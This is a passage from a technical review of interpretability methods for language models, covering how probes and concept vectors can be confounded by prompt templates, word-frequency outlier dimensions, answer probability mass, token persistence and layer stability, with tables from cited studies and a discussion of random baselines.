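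The new token also has a weakness, because it is part of the answer and its activation reflects the wording as well as the preference. The final probes were already about 80% accurate at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, which suggests that word choice alone separates many of the answers. But the best probe was still more than 95% accurate on a separate set of questions with different vocabulary.

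Template tokens can also be the best place to read activations. *Temporal Preference Concepts* found, with a different set of prompts, that long-term and short-term choices separated clearly at the word "assistant", just before the newline. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared several tokens for predicting which tasks a model prefers. In Gemma-3-27B, the best token was the marker that ends the user's turn, and in Qwen-3.5-122B it was the final newline before the reply. Averaging activations over the words of the task was clearly worse in Gemma.

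The different purposes of these prompts may explain the disagreement. A model may gather the relevant information at the end of the prompt when it is about to make a choice, but it is less likely to do so when it is reading someone else's answer. Researchers should compare several tokens and choose one using data that is not in the final test.

### Design rules

The two classes should have the same distribution of token counts. Devbunova matched lengths in characters, which can leave differences in token count. Rios-Sialer and colleagues were stricter in another of their experiments, where all 320 prompts had 34 tokens and paired prompts differed only in the goal they described.

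Both classes should also use the same template, and the researcher should read the same kind of token at the same position in each. This is harder when the concept lies in the framing, as with evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts that shared a task and matched in style, length and topic, differing only in words that suggested a test or ordinary use. Noël's results suggest that researchers should write many versions of even closely matched pairs like these. If the template-specific parts of his directions are unrelated, averaging over all 36 combinations would raise the common part from 27% to about 70% of the squared length.

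The final test should use a template that was not used to find the direction or to choose the token and layer. The test must include examples of both classes in this template, since otherwise the template would again reveal the label. If the direction works only in the original templates, it depends on them.

A direction can pass all these tests and still reflect wording. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, trained probes on answers with explicit time phrases, such as "in the next 30 days". The probes were 96–99% accurate on new questions of the same kind, but only 77–83.5% on answers without such phrases. Even those answers differed in more than time horizon, because the long-term ones tended to be more abstract.

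## Word frequency and answer probability

Two sets of texts can match in length, template and topic and still differ in what the model is likely to write next. A language model is trained to predict the next token, so its last layers hold much information about how common each word is and how probable each answer is. Directions that encode this information can be mistaken for concepts.

### Outlier dimensions that favour common words

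A model scores each vocabulary item t by taking the dot product of its final normalized activation h with that item's row u(t) in the unembedding matrix. Any such score splits into two sums:

score(t) = Σ hᵢuᵢ(t) over the outlier dimensions + Σ hᵢuᵢ(t) over all other dimensions

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, used this split to find out what the outlier dimensions of the last layer do. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median value over 50,000 texts ranked among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero had the following effects:

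| Model | Outlier dimensions | Next-token accuracy | Distinct tokens predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% → 34.3% | 7,504 → 11,116 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% → 41.9% | 6,334 → 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% → 41.8% | 8,034 → 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% → 41.0% | 8,317 → 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% → 32.2% | 8,171 → 11,233 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% → 42.5% | 7,911 → 9,026 |
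| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% → 48.0% | 8,229 → 8,539 |
| Stable LM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% → 30.2% | 8,029 → 1,821 |

Removing as many random coordinates as there are outlier dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia 12B and zeroed everything else, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 texts and was right 4.7% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% when they kept 36 random coordinates instead.

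The pattern comes from the unembedding matrix, where a word's entry in many outlier dimensions correlates with how common the word is. A large and nearly constant activation in these dimensions therefore raises the scores of common words in every context, even when a rarer word is appropriate. When Pythia 12B predicts "States", the outlier dimensions still add about 5 to the score of "the", as much as they add when the model predicts "the". "States" gets the highest score because the other 5,084 coordinates add even more to it.

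This account fits the first five models in the table. In OPT and Gemma, the contributions of the outlier dimensions cancel out almost completely. In Stable LM, removing these dimensions makes the predictions less varied, so they must do something else.

Older models also store word frequency in the bias of the final LayerNorm, a learned vector that GPT-2 adds just before the unembedding. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) found that in GPT-2 small, the dot product of this bias with a word's output embedding has a rank correlation of 0.78 with the word's frequency. Removing the bias moved the average prediction of GPT-2 small far from the true word frequencies, but had little effect in GPT-2 XL. The RMSNorm used in current models has no such bias.

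*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) reports conflicting evidence from an encoder. Removing outlier dimensions from BERT made it predict common words more often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the definition of an outlier may explain the disagreement. The 2022 paper also found that the size of the outlier values correlated with the frequency of the token the model was reading. "Frequency direction" can therefore refer to the frequency of the current word or of the next one, and a result about one does not apply to the other.

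### A single direction for the default prediction

The tendency to predict common words is easier to see in a model with only one vector to inspect. In *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, Wang (2026) trained a 130-million-parameter recurrent network that updates one vector of 2,496 numbers at every token. The mean of this vector is about 107 long, and a typical state is 132 long. (The paper gives the ratio as 58%, but these lengths imply 81%.) A mean that long should give unrelated states a cosine of about 107²/132² ≈ 0.66, and Wang measured about 0.65 between states 1,500 tokens apart.

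When Wang passed the mean through the output layer, the comma, "and", "the" and "in" scored highest. Across the whole vocabulary, the scores have a rank correlation of 0.46 with word frequency in the training text, so the mean is related to word frequency but does not simply encode it. Wang also gave a smaller version of the network a separate output bias that could have represented word frequency instead, but the mean became only 6% shorter. The mean may also help keep the state's length steady for normalization. Wang trained each model only once, and the direction's effect on predictions is unknown because Wang did not test removing it.

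### How word frequency enters a concept vector

Like the offset, this default prediction stays in a raw average of activations but mostly cancels in a difference of means. Some of it remains because the outlier dimensions vary a little, and in some of them the activation correlates with the frequency of the word the model predicts.

Suppose a researcher compares formal texts with casual ones, all cut off after 100 words, and the formal texts tend to continue with rarer words. The difference of means will then contain a component that lowers the scores of common words. The logit lens would list rare, scholarly-sounding words for this vector, which could look like confirmation that it represents formality. This example is derived from the arithmetic, not measured. Researchers can check for this problem by comparing the frequencies of the predicted next words in the two classes before naming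 the vector.

### Directions that regulate confidence

Frequency is closely tied to confidence, since predicting common words is a reasonable fallback when the context gives a model little information about the next word. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons in the last feed-forward block that raise or lower each word's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. They also studied "entropy neurons", which change the model's confidence, usually without changing its top prediction.

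Entropy neurons lengthen the activation along directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. The final normalization then divides by a larger length, so every score shrinks. If two candidate words have scores of 4 and 2, the first gets 88% of the probability they share. Halving the scores to 2 and 1 lowers its share to 73% but doesn't change which word ranks first.

A direction that barely moves the scores can also change the prediction. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) altered the final activations of ten models along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least, while holding the normalization scale fixed. On average, this changed the predictions several times as much as random alterations of the same length did. These directions contain much of the difference between the leading candidates,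 such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". Acharya and colleagues found that concept vectors tend to lie along low-variance axes of the unembedding, so some of those vectors may encode a choice between likely next words.

### Answer mass

In question answering, the equivalent of a likely next word is a likely answer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that vectors credited with correctness, safety or social bias follow the probabilities that the model gives to its own answers. They define the mass of an answer a as the total probability of all continuations that give it:

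m(a) = Σ P(y | question), over every continuation y whose answer is a

The reply "12", the reply "The answer is 12" and a page of working that ends in 12 all count towards the probability mass of the answer 12. Yu and colleagues call the set of continuations that give an answer its "basin".

To estimate probability mass for mathematics problems, they sampled many solutions and counted how often each answer occurred. For multiple-choice questions, they averaged the model's scores for the option letters over different orders of the options, to reduce any preference for a letter or position, and converted the averages to probabilities.

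The main experiments used four models without instruction tuning: Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and Gemma 3 4B and 12B. The multiple-choice questions came from ARC-Challenge (school science), BBQ (social bias) and SafetyBench (safety). Each dataset marks an answer to each question as correct, so a "bias" or "safety" label here means the model should choose one listed answer over another.

### When labels and answer mass conflict

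To separate the correctness label from the answer's probability mass, Yu and colleagues trained two correctness probes for each model and dataset. They trained one on pairs in which the correct answer had much more mass than the wrong one, and the other on pairs in which the wrong answer had much more. The labels were accurate in both cases. The baseline needed no training and chose the answer with the highest average log-probability per token.

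In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the probe trained on agreeing pairs scored above the baseline and the probe trained on conflicting pairs scored below it. Scoring below the baseline is a weaker result than a full reversal. On ARC-Challenge, the baseline was right on 50–65% of questions and guessing would be right on 25%, so a probe could score below the baseline and still do better than chance.

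In another experiment, the probes never saw a correct answer during training. Yu and colleagues gave them pairs of wrong answers and trained them to score the one with more mass higher. They then used the probes to choose among all the answers to new questions:

| Model | ARC-Challenge: baseline | ARC-Challenge: wrong-answer probe | SafetyBench: baseline | SafetyBench: wrong-answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
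| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.0% | 78.0% | 55.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.4% | 81.0% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 69.7% | 45.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.4% | 83.3% | 51.7% | 66.7% |

This is probably because these models usually give the correct answer the most probability, so a probe that finds the most probable answer also finds the correct one. High accuracy at choosing correct answers therefore does not show that a probe has learned correctness from its labels. But a wrong answer with more probability may also be more plausible, in which case the probe could have learned the model's estimate of how likely an answer is to be true.

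The baseline is also fairly weak, because it scores each answer's text without showing the model the other options, while the mass comes from prompts that list them all. A baseline that chooses the answer with the most mass would be a more direct comparison.

The effect was smaller in free-form mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote 128 step-by-step solutions to each problem, and each probe chose one. The probe trained on agreeing pairs chose a correct solution for 78.7% of 188 test problems, compared with 70.7% for the probe trained on conflicting pairs, a difference of 15 problems. Training on conflicting pairs weakened the probe but did not reverse it. Why its accuracy stayed this high is unclear, because even a random choice will often be right if most of the sampled solutions are correct.

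Yu and colleagues also tested steering, but only in Gemma 3 4B. They averaged the difference between correct and wrong answers into one vector and added it while the model scored answers to BBQ and SafetyBench questions. The answer with the higher probability before steering gained more log-probability than the other, whether it was correct or wrong.

### A two-answer example

A vector can reverse in this way even if the model represents truth perfectly. Take questions with two answers, one with a mass of 0.8 and the other with 0.2. Suppose that the activation at the end of an answer has one coordinate equal to the logarithm of its mass, and another equal to 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false. Where the correct answer has more mass, the correct-minus-wrong difference is

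(ln 0.8 − ln 0.2, 1 − 0) = (1.39, 1)

When the wrong answer has more probability mass, the difference is (−1.39, 1). A difference of means averages these differences over the training questions. The table shows the resulting vector and how far it scores the correct answer above the wrong one on new questions. A negative number means the vector scores the wrong answer higher.

| Training questions | Vector (mass, truth) | Test: correct answer has more mass | Test: wrong answer has more mass |
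|---|---|---|---|
| Mass and label always agree | (1.39, 1) | 2.92 | −0.92 |
| They agree in 80% | (0.83, 1) | 2.15 | −0.15 |
| They agree in 50% | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| They always conflict | (−1.39, 1) | −0.92 | 2.92 |

The truth coordinate is perfect in every row, but the vector is reliable only in the third. A reversal shows that the vector's mass component outweighs any truth component on those questions, but not that the truth component is zero.

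The second row resembles an ordinary dataset. If a model gives the correct answer the highest probability on 80% of the training questions, the average difference still points towards higher probability, and the vector fails on exactly the questions the model gets wrong. A test set with the same 80% would give an accuracy of 80%, which would hide the fact that the vector tracks probability rather than correctness.

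Yu and colleagues built their steering vectors from questions on which label and mass agreed, as in the first row. Their reversal is therefore strong evidence about vectors built from such data, but a vector built from balanced data might behave differently. A simpler possible explanation for the reversal is that the vector only makes the model more confident. If it multiplied the log-odds between the two answers by 1.2, for example, an answer with a mass of 0.80 would rise to 0.84 and one with 0.20 would fall to 0.16. The vector would then help the correct answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others without representing which answer is correct. Comparing it with random vectors of the same length would help show how specific the effect is.

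### Probes that disagree with the model's output

If probes could read only the model's preference, they should do no better than the model's own output at telling true from false. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, made this comparison for 15 models and five datasets. For each model they took the half of the claims on which its answer of "yes" or "no" was most confident. They then measured how well a probe ranked true claims above false ones and subtracted the AUROC of the model's own confidence. The table gives the median advantage over the models:

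| Dataset | Confident answers that were wrong | Difference-of-means probe | Logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 39% | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another) | 26% | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 18% | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 17% | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| Geometry of Truth (simple facts) | 12% | +0.03 | +0.13 |

On TruthfulQA, both kinds of probe beat the output in every model, which is evidence against the claim that probes detect nothing beyond that output. On other datasets, the typical advantage was mostly small, and Gorbett and colleagues point out that a probe can add little if the model is usually right when it is confident.

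Part of the advantage may come from a poor measure of the model's preference. On the simple facts, the logistic probe for GPT-J-6B had an AUROC 0.54 higher than that of the model's confidence. Since an AUROC cannot exceed 1, the model's confidence scored at most 0.46, which is worse than guessing. A probe may also learn how true answers are worded in a dataset.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show that a model's stated answer can be misleading. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe trained on other types of argument still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

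Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was already in the output. The model scored "yes" above "no" on every question, so its preferred answer did not indicate whether a conclusion was valid. However, the difference between the two scores tended to be larger for valid conclusions and separated them from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off for a "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe outperformed the score difference by 0.076 in this model and by only 0.008 in the 8B version. A comparison between a probe and the model's preference should therefore use the scores themselves.

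The gap can be larger when a model has to recall facts. *Inside-Out* (2025) ranked a model's sampled answers with a linear probe and with scores based on output probabilities. According to Villuri and colleagues, it found a relative gap of 40% in favour of the probe.

To separate truth from the probability of a text, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) included negated statements such as "Paris is not in France", which are often false but have a probable ending. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability that Llama 2 70B gave its text was 0.85 for statements about which country a city is in, and −0.63 for the negated versions.

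In the early layers of Llama 2 13B, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions for the plain and negated versions, as expected if the direction tracked how closely the city and country are associated. In later layers, the two sets separated in the same direction. Text probability does not easily explain this change, but the probability of the answer "true" might, since a model that judges both kinds of statement correctly would favour "true" for the true statements in each set.

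These results suggest that vectors from ordinary question-answering data usually mix correctness with the model's preference, and that accuracy on similar data cannot tell the two apart. They do not rule out that some correctness vectors represent correctness. The evidence for reversal is limited to a few settings. The four main models have 4 to 14 billion parameters and come from two families, most of the tasks are multiple-choice, and steering was tested on only one model. The experiments did not cover directions for sentiment or for refusing a request, where there may be no list of answers to compare.

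### Confidence as a concept of its own

A probe can also detect the model's confidence before the model answers. Yu and colleagues measured how concentrated the answers to a question are by the chance that two sampled answers agree, which is the sum of the squared answer probabilities. Two answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.82, while an even split gives 0.5. Linear probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt correctly ordered 63–78% of question pairs by this measure. A probe that predicts whether the model will answer correctly could rely on the same information, because a model's sampled answers tend to agree on questions that are easy for it.

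Correctness probes therefore need confidence as a baseline, and they do not always beat it. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of code-writing models, reports an AUROC of 0.842 for a probe on DiffuCoder and 0.838 for the best confidence score. On Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe reached 0.677 and confidence 0.703. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations from early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included question difficulty. These activations could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which difficulty cannot do, so comparing answers to the same question is a better test of a correctness direction than overall accuracy.

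A direction that fails such a test may still be a good confidence direction. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes experiments by Kumaran in which a model answered a question, stated its confidence, and later chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. The stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In Gemma models, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained. It is reasonable to label this direction "confidence" rather than "correctness", because it affects behaviour in the way the name "confidence" suggests.

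Even "confidence" may cover several directions. *Not One Belief* also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that the direction of an accuracy probe was almost at right angles to the one behind a model's stated confidence. To tell such signals apart, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compared probes on the token after an answer with a baseline that combined the answer's correctness and average log-probability with the model's stated confidence and its later check of the answer. A separate baseline that used only the wording and length of the question and answer did not account for the probe results.

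## Why stability across tokens or layers does not establish meaning

Structural directions can be stable across both tokens and layers, which is another reason they can be mistaken for concepts. An article's topic lasts for many tokens while individual words change, so a direction whose coordinate changes slowly along a text seems a good candidate for an abstract concept. Similarly, a concept vector that keeps its orientation from one layer to the next seems to be one the model has finished computing.

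### Measuring how long a signal lasts

To measure persistence across tokens, take a direction v and record the coordinate v·h at every token of a text. Subtract the average for that text and call the result z(t). The autocorrelation at lag k compares tokens that are k places apart:

r(k) = mean of z(t)·z(t + k) / mean of z(t)²

The value of r(k) is near 1 if the coordinate at one token predicts the coordinate k tokens later, and near 0 if the two are unrelated. The direction's timescale is the first lag k at which r(k) falls below a fixed threshold.

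Token position alone can give a coordinate a long timescale. If a coordinate rises steadily from the start of a 1,000-token text to its end, its autocorrelation at a lag of 100 tokens, r(100), is about 0.78, whatever the text is about. Subtracting the coordinate's average over the text doesn't remove this correlation, because the rise remains.

A single timescale can also hide changes within a text, since the correlation with earlier tokens depends on position, as Lubana and colleagues found.

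### Thirty-one slow directions

The forum post *the residual stream has a geometry of time* applied the timescale measure to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 5,000 web documents of 1,024 tokens each. It is a preliminary report on one model and one layer. Its author compared 512 random directions, the top 256 principal components, and 256 "time-lagged" directions chosen to be slow. A time-lagged direction maximizes

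vᵀC(lag)v / vᵀC(0)v

where C(0) is the covariance matrix of the activations and C(lag) combines their covariances with activations at several later tokens. Dividing by the ordinary variance stops the search from simply picking directions with high variance.

The 90th-percentile timescale was 17 tokens for the time-lagged directions and 1 token for the other two sets. About 31 directions accounted for 80% of the total amount by which timescales exceeded the median for random directions. Random mixtures of these 31 were also slow, with a median timescale of 25 tokens, compared with 1.5 for random mixtures of the top 31 principal components.

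PCA can miss slow directions because a combination of fast components can be slow. Suppose 20 components have equal variance and are uncorrelated at the same token. If each has an autocorrelation of only 0.04 at some lag, and a correlation of 0.04 with every other component at that lag, their sum has an autocorrelation of 20 × 0.04 = 0.8. This may be why removing the top principal components from the activations destroyed persistence as thoroughly as removing the slow directions did. The result is therefore not evidence that the model keeps lasting information in a separate place.

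Shuffling the tokens within each document reduced the 90th-percentile timescale of the slow directions from 17 tokens to 1. Slowness therefore depends on the order of the tokens, not only on which tokens a document contains. But shuffling breaks up a page of legal boilerplate as thoroughly as a discussion of one subject, so this control cannot show whether a slow direction tracks the boilerplate or the subject.

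The author looked for passages of at least eight tokens in which a direction's coordinate stayed above its 95th percentile. A typical random mixture of the slow directions had such a passage in 126 of 500 documents, compared with 18 for a mixture of the top 31 principal components. The passages mostly reflected register, formatting, source templates and leftovers from web scraping. This evidence is rough, since the author inspected ten directions from each set and used coarse labels. One of the 31 directions was PC1 itself, which in many models mainly reflects massive activations.

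If a researcher takes honest examples from an encyclopedia and deceptive ones from forum posts, the difference between their mean activations may contain a direction that reflects the source and changes slowly across tokens. The coordinate along that direction would stay high throughout each honest text, and the researcher could mistake it for a lasting representation of honesty.

### Held properties and running variables

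The author distinguishes two kinds of slow signal. A held property, such as register, stays steady within a passage and differs between passages. A running variable, which might be a count or an intermediate conclusion in a proof, changes as the text proceeds but remains readable from the same direction. The web documents mostly showed held properties.

The proposed test uses texts such as multi-step proofs or long programs, in which researchers can label a variable at each point. They would regress the direction's coordinate on that label within each document. The coordinate would follow the label if the direction tracks a running variable, but would stay near one level if it tracks a property of the whole document.

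The test would also need a control for position. If a proof completes a step every 20 tokens, the step number is almost exactly the token position divided by 20, so a direction that encodes only position would pass. Proofs with steps of very different lengths would separate step number from position.

Even a well-controlled finding that a direction is stable would not show whether the direction is structural. A text's topic, which is a concept, persists across tokens, but so does its formatting, which someone could mistake for a concept.

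### Slow features that carry content

Some slow directions do represent content. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) trained ordinary SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and on a layer of a small Pythia model, then measured how much of a feature's signal remained in the activations after the feature became active. As a control, it joined sentences from different documents, which leaves each sentence intact but removes the continuity between them.

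The signal faded more slowly in real documents than in the mixed ones, so part of the persistence depends on the document as a whole. This comparison is a finer control than shuffling every token, but sentences in a document share a source and a style as well as a topic, so it cannot separate the effects of the three.

Luo and colleagues then trained an SAE in which each feature has a memory:

state(t) = λ·state(t − 1) + (1 − λ)·activity(t)

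Training sets a separate λ for each feature. Once a feature stops being active, its state halves every ln 0.5 / ln λ tokens, which is about 7 tokens for λ = 0.9 and 69 for λ = 0.99. Most features' states decayed quickly. A linear probe on the features with the slowest decay predicted the current subject of the text nearly as well as a probe on features selected using subject labels.

That is good evidence that slow features can carry information about content. But we can't tell from λ which ones do, because training favours a high λ whenever remembering a feature improves reconstruction. Remembering a feature for a page template could improve it as much as remembering one for a topic.

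Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, removed this ambiguity by using artificial texts with a known structure. A program starts with one symbol, replaces it with a pair, and keeps replacing each symbol with a pair until there are 32 tokens. A hidden symbol one level above the tokens governs two of them and a symbol two levels up governs four, so the influence of more abstract symbols lasts longer.

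In a five-layer transformer trained on these texts, persistence across tokens does come from abstract structure. The known hidden symbols accounted for 55–95% of the autocorrelation of the fourth layer's whole activations, measured after subtracting the mean at each position. The contributions of the three main symbols dropped to zero at lags of 2, 4 and 8 tokens, exactly where their spans ended.

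Pretrained language models behaved similarly. In Gemma 2 9B, for instance, autocorrelation grew with depth, and removing long-lasting SAE features reduced it. But nobody knows the hidden variables behind real text, so these features could stand for topics, templates or both. A direct test would vary the topic while holding the format fixed, and vice versa, then check which change moves the slow coordinate.

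### Why concept vectors stay similar between layers

For persistence across layers, Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, defines directional stability as

DS(ℓ) = v(ℓ)·v(ℓ − 1)

where v(ℓ) is the difference of means at layer ℓ, scaled to length 1. A value near 1 means that the vector hardly turned between the two layers.

DS between neighbouring layers tends to be high for almost any vector, because each layer adds to what is already in the residual stream. If the difference between two class means has a length of 10, and the next layer adds a difference of length 1 at right angles to it, DS is 0.995. The same holds for an accidental difference between two random sets of texts. This would explain why the "pseudo-concept" vectors from randomly drawn texts, described at the start, were as stable between neighbouring layers as real concept vectors.

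A structural component can also hide a concept that is still changing. In the earlier example of prompt length, a vector contained 80 units from a massive activation and 5 from the concept. Middle layers carry massive activations forward nearly unchanged. Suppose that the concept's part meanwhile turns by a right angle, so the vector changes from (80, 5, 0) to (80, 0, 5). Then

DS = 6,400 / 6,425 ≈ 0.996

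The vector looks settled, although the concept's own direction has nothing in common with its direction one layer earlier.

A low cosine can also mislead, because it may only reflect too small a sample. *Geometric Evolution Maps*, also by Henry, split each set of 250 text pairs in half and computed a difference of means from each half at the same layer. The two vectors had an average cosine of about 0.97 in seven models but only 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B, where 250 pairs were not enough to determine the direction reliably.

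### Do settled directions work better?

Henry published both papers in May 2026 and substantially revised them in August, withdrawing many of the original claims. The papers divide a model's layers into regions using a measure of how well two classes separate:

S(ℓ) = (distance between class means) / √(within-class variance, summed over coordinates)

Each region surrounds a peak in S and ends at a low point or at the model's last layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* calls the vector at a region's last layer the "settled direction" and the layer after it the "handoff layer". According to the May version, the vector's rotation determined the handoff layer. The August version corrects this, because the software had always used only the region's boundary.

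The evidence that these vectors have settled is modest. The average cosine between the settled direction and the vector at the handoff layer was 0.906, but 493 of the 1,091 comparisons were between the final layer and itself, which always gives 1. The other 598 averaged 0.828. Those comparisons covered only a single step between layers, so Henry withdrew the claim that the direction remains stable through the rest of the model.

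*Geometric Evolution Maps* tested the practical claim that a direction works better once it has settled. It removed concept directions either at the handoff layers or at the layers where S peaked, then measured how much separation remained at the final layer. Removal at the handoff layers had the larger effect in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept (69%).

This comparison confounds settling with depth. A handoff layer is never earlier than the peak of its region, and removal at a later layer leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the separation. A fair test therefore requires control layers at the same depth that were not chosen for being settled. The table shows results for both the original and corrected controls. The advantage is the additional percentage of the separation eliminated by removal at the handoff layers, compared with removal at the control layers.

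| Control | Combinations | Handoff layers did better | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control layer, May version | 374 | 88.0% | +32.5 points |
| One control layer, repeated for August version | 382 | 94.5% | +41.9 points |
| One control layer per handoff layer, 25 models | 425 | 61.2% | +3.6 points |
| One control layer per handoff layer, all 29 models | 493 | 53.3% | −5.7 points |

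The original control was unfair in two ways. A concept usually has several regions. The experiment removed its direction at every handoff layer, 2.57 on average, but the control removed it at only one. That layer also matched the depth of the shallowest handoff layer, so it was on average 36% of the way through the model, while the deepest handoff layer was at 96%.

Depth was probably the bigger problem. In a separate experiment on three models, removing the direction at the deepest handoff layer had more effect than removing it at any other single handoff layer in 40 of 42 cases. In two of those models, removing it at every handoff layer had less effect than removing it at only the single most effective layer, so removing it at more layers doesn't always increase the effect.

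When each handoff layer was compared with a matched control layer, the advantage disappeared across the full set of models. It averaged −5.7 points, but GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium dominate that average, so it does not show that the control layers were better. In those two models, removing the direction often increased the separation, for reasons the paper could not establish. Without them, the average is +1.9 points.

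The 25-model figure also leaves out the two Gemma 2 models, for which 250 pairs may be too few. The small advantage it shows depends on the choice of models and statistical test, and only one of eight combinations gave a p-value below 0.05.

The corrected control could still miss a small benefit from settling. The last region of every concept ends at the model's final layer, so there is no later layer to compare it with. In 453 of the 493 combinations, at least one control layer therefore came from inside a region, often right next to the handoff layer, and neighbouring layers tend to give similar results. But the control is strong evidence against a benefit of 32.5 points, and Henry now attributes the advantage over the peak layers mostly to depth.

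### High coherence without separation

*The Concept Allocation Zone* also measures "coherence", which is PC1's share of the variance after pooling the activations of both classes. Henry uses it to judge whether a concept forms a single clean direction. But PCA does not use the class labels, so PC1 may be unrelated to the difference between the classes.

The following examples have 100 independent, normally distributed coordinates and two classes of equal size. Each coordinate has a variance of 1 within each class unless the table shows a different value. Accuracy is that of the best linear classifier.

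| Activations | Coherence | Separation S | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class means equal; one coordinate has variance 900 | 90% | 0 | 50% |
| Class means differ by 6 in one coordinate | 9% | 0.60 | 99.9% |
| Class means differ by 6 in one coordinate; another has variance 900 | 89% | 0.19 | 99.9% |

Coherence is high in the first row, where the classes are identical, and low in the second, where a classifier can tell them apart almost perfectly. The third row adds a high-variance coordinate unrelated to the classes. Coherence rises to 89% and S falls by two-thirds, but the classes are as easy to separate as before.

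The same thing could happen in a real model if a structural component grows or shrinks between layers. S would then rise or fall even if the concept had not changed, and the region boundaries could move with it.

Henry acknowledges that coherence can be high when the classes do not separate, and recommends reading it together with S. Even high values of both do not confirm that PC1 separates the classes. When S = 1, the difference between the class means accounts for only a fifth of the pooled variance, so an unrelated axis could hold up to 80%. The highest S among seven concepts in GPT-2 XL was 1.17. The cosine between PC1 and the difference of means would be a more direct check.

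The paper also ranks regions by a score that increases with the height of a region's peak, its width and its coherence, so a dominant structural axis could raise the score. Henry reports that the score does not predict how much effect removing the direction has.

The August version confirms none of the framework's seven predictions. One prediction was that concepts form in a similar order in different models. In May, the typical rank correlation between each model's order and the average order was 0.473, but a new analysis of 29 models gave 0.05. A later study with 17 concepts found 0.404, partly because it chose each concept's main region differently.

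### Stable directions with the wrong name

Four of the 17 concepts in *Geometric Evolution Maps* had faulty training texts at some stage, and two of them show most directly why a stable direction can still have the wrong label. For "moral valence", each pair should have contrasted a text that makes a moral judgment with one that makes none, but the second text usually described something morally bad. Human raters checked ten of the pairs, and none met the standard for a valid pair.

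The resulting vector distinguishes good from bad rather than moral judgment from its absence. *Geometric Evolution Maps* nevertheless describes it as stable and well estimated, along with the directions for "causation" and "deception", which had similar problems.

For "exfiltration", the unauthorized transfer of data, about 72% of the original pairs had their labels reversed. If the reversed pairs are otherwise like the rest, the expected difference of means is

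0.28·D − 0.72·D = −0.44·D

where D is the correct difference. The vector points the wrong way at every layer. The paper measures rotation with absolute cosines, which ignore sign, so with enough data the reversed vector would appear exactly as stable as the correct one. Henry has since corrected the labels.

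## Comparisons with random directions, shuffled labels and untrained models

Settled directions lost their advantage once the control layers matched them in depth, so the choice of comparison can decide a result. Researchers usually compare concept directions with something random. A null family is a set of comparison directions that lack the claimed meaning but keep certain other properties of the original, chosen by the researcher. Researchers apply the same idea to probes by randomizing the labels, and to whole models by randomizing the weights.

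| Baseline | What it preserves | What it destroys | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random directions (all directions equally likely) | The strength of the intervention | Any relation to the model's activations | The effect exceeds that of an arbitrary push |
| Random directions within the top principal components | The high-variance subspace | The particular direction within it | Pushing along high-variance axes is not enough |
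| Sign-randomized contrasts | The pairs of texts and the averaging | The consistent order of subtraction | The order of subtraction matters |
| Random-label probe tasks | The activations, the type of probe and the set of labels | The link between label and meaning | The probe does more than memorize |
| Randomly initialized networks | The architecture and the input text | Everything the model learned | Training contributed to the result |

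The first four baselines can't rule out a confound such as text length. If every deceptive text is ten tokens longer than its honest partner, randomizing the directions, signs or labels removes the length difference along with any difference in honesty. A direction that reflects only length could therefore beat all four baselines. Ruling this out requires either balancing length across the honest and deceptive texts or removing the length component from the direction before the test.

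### Matching directions by output change

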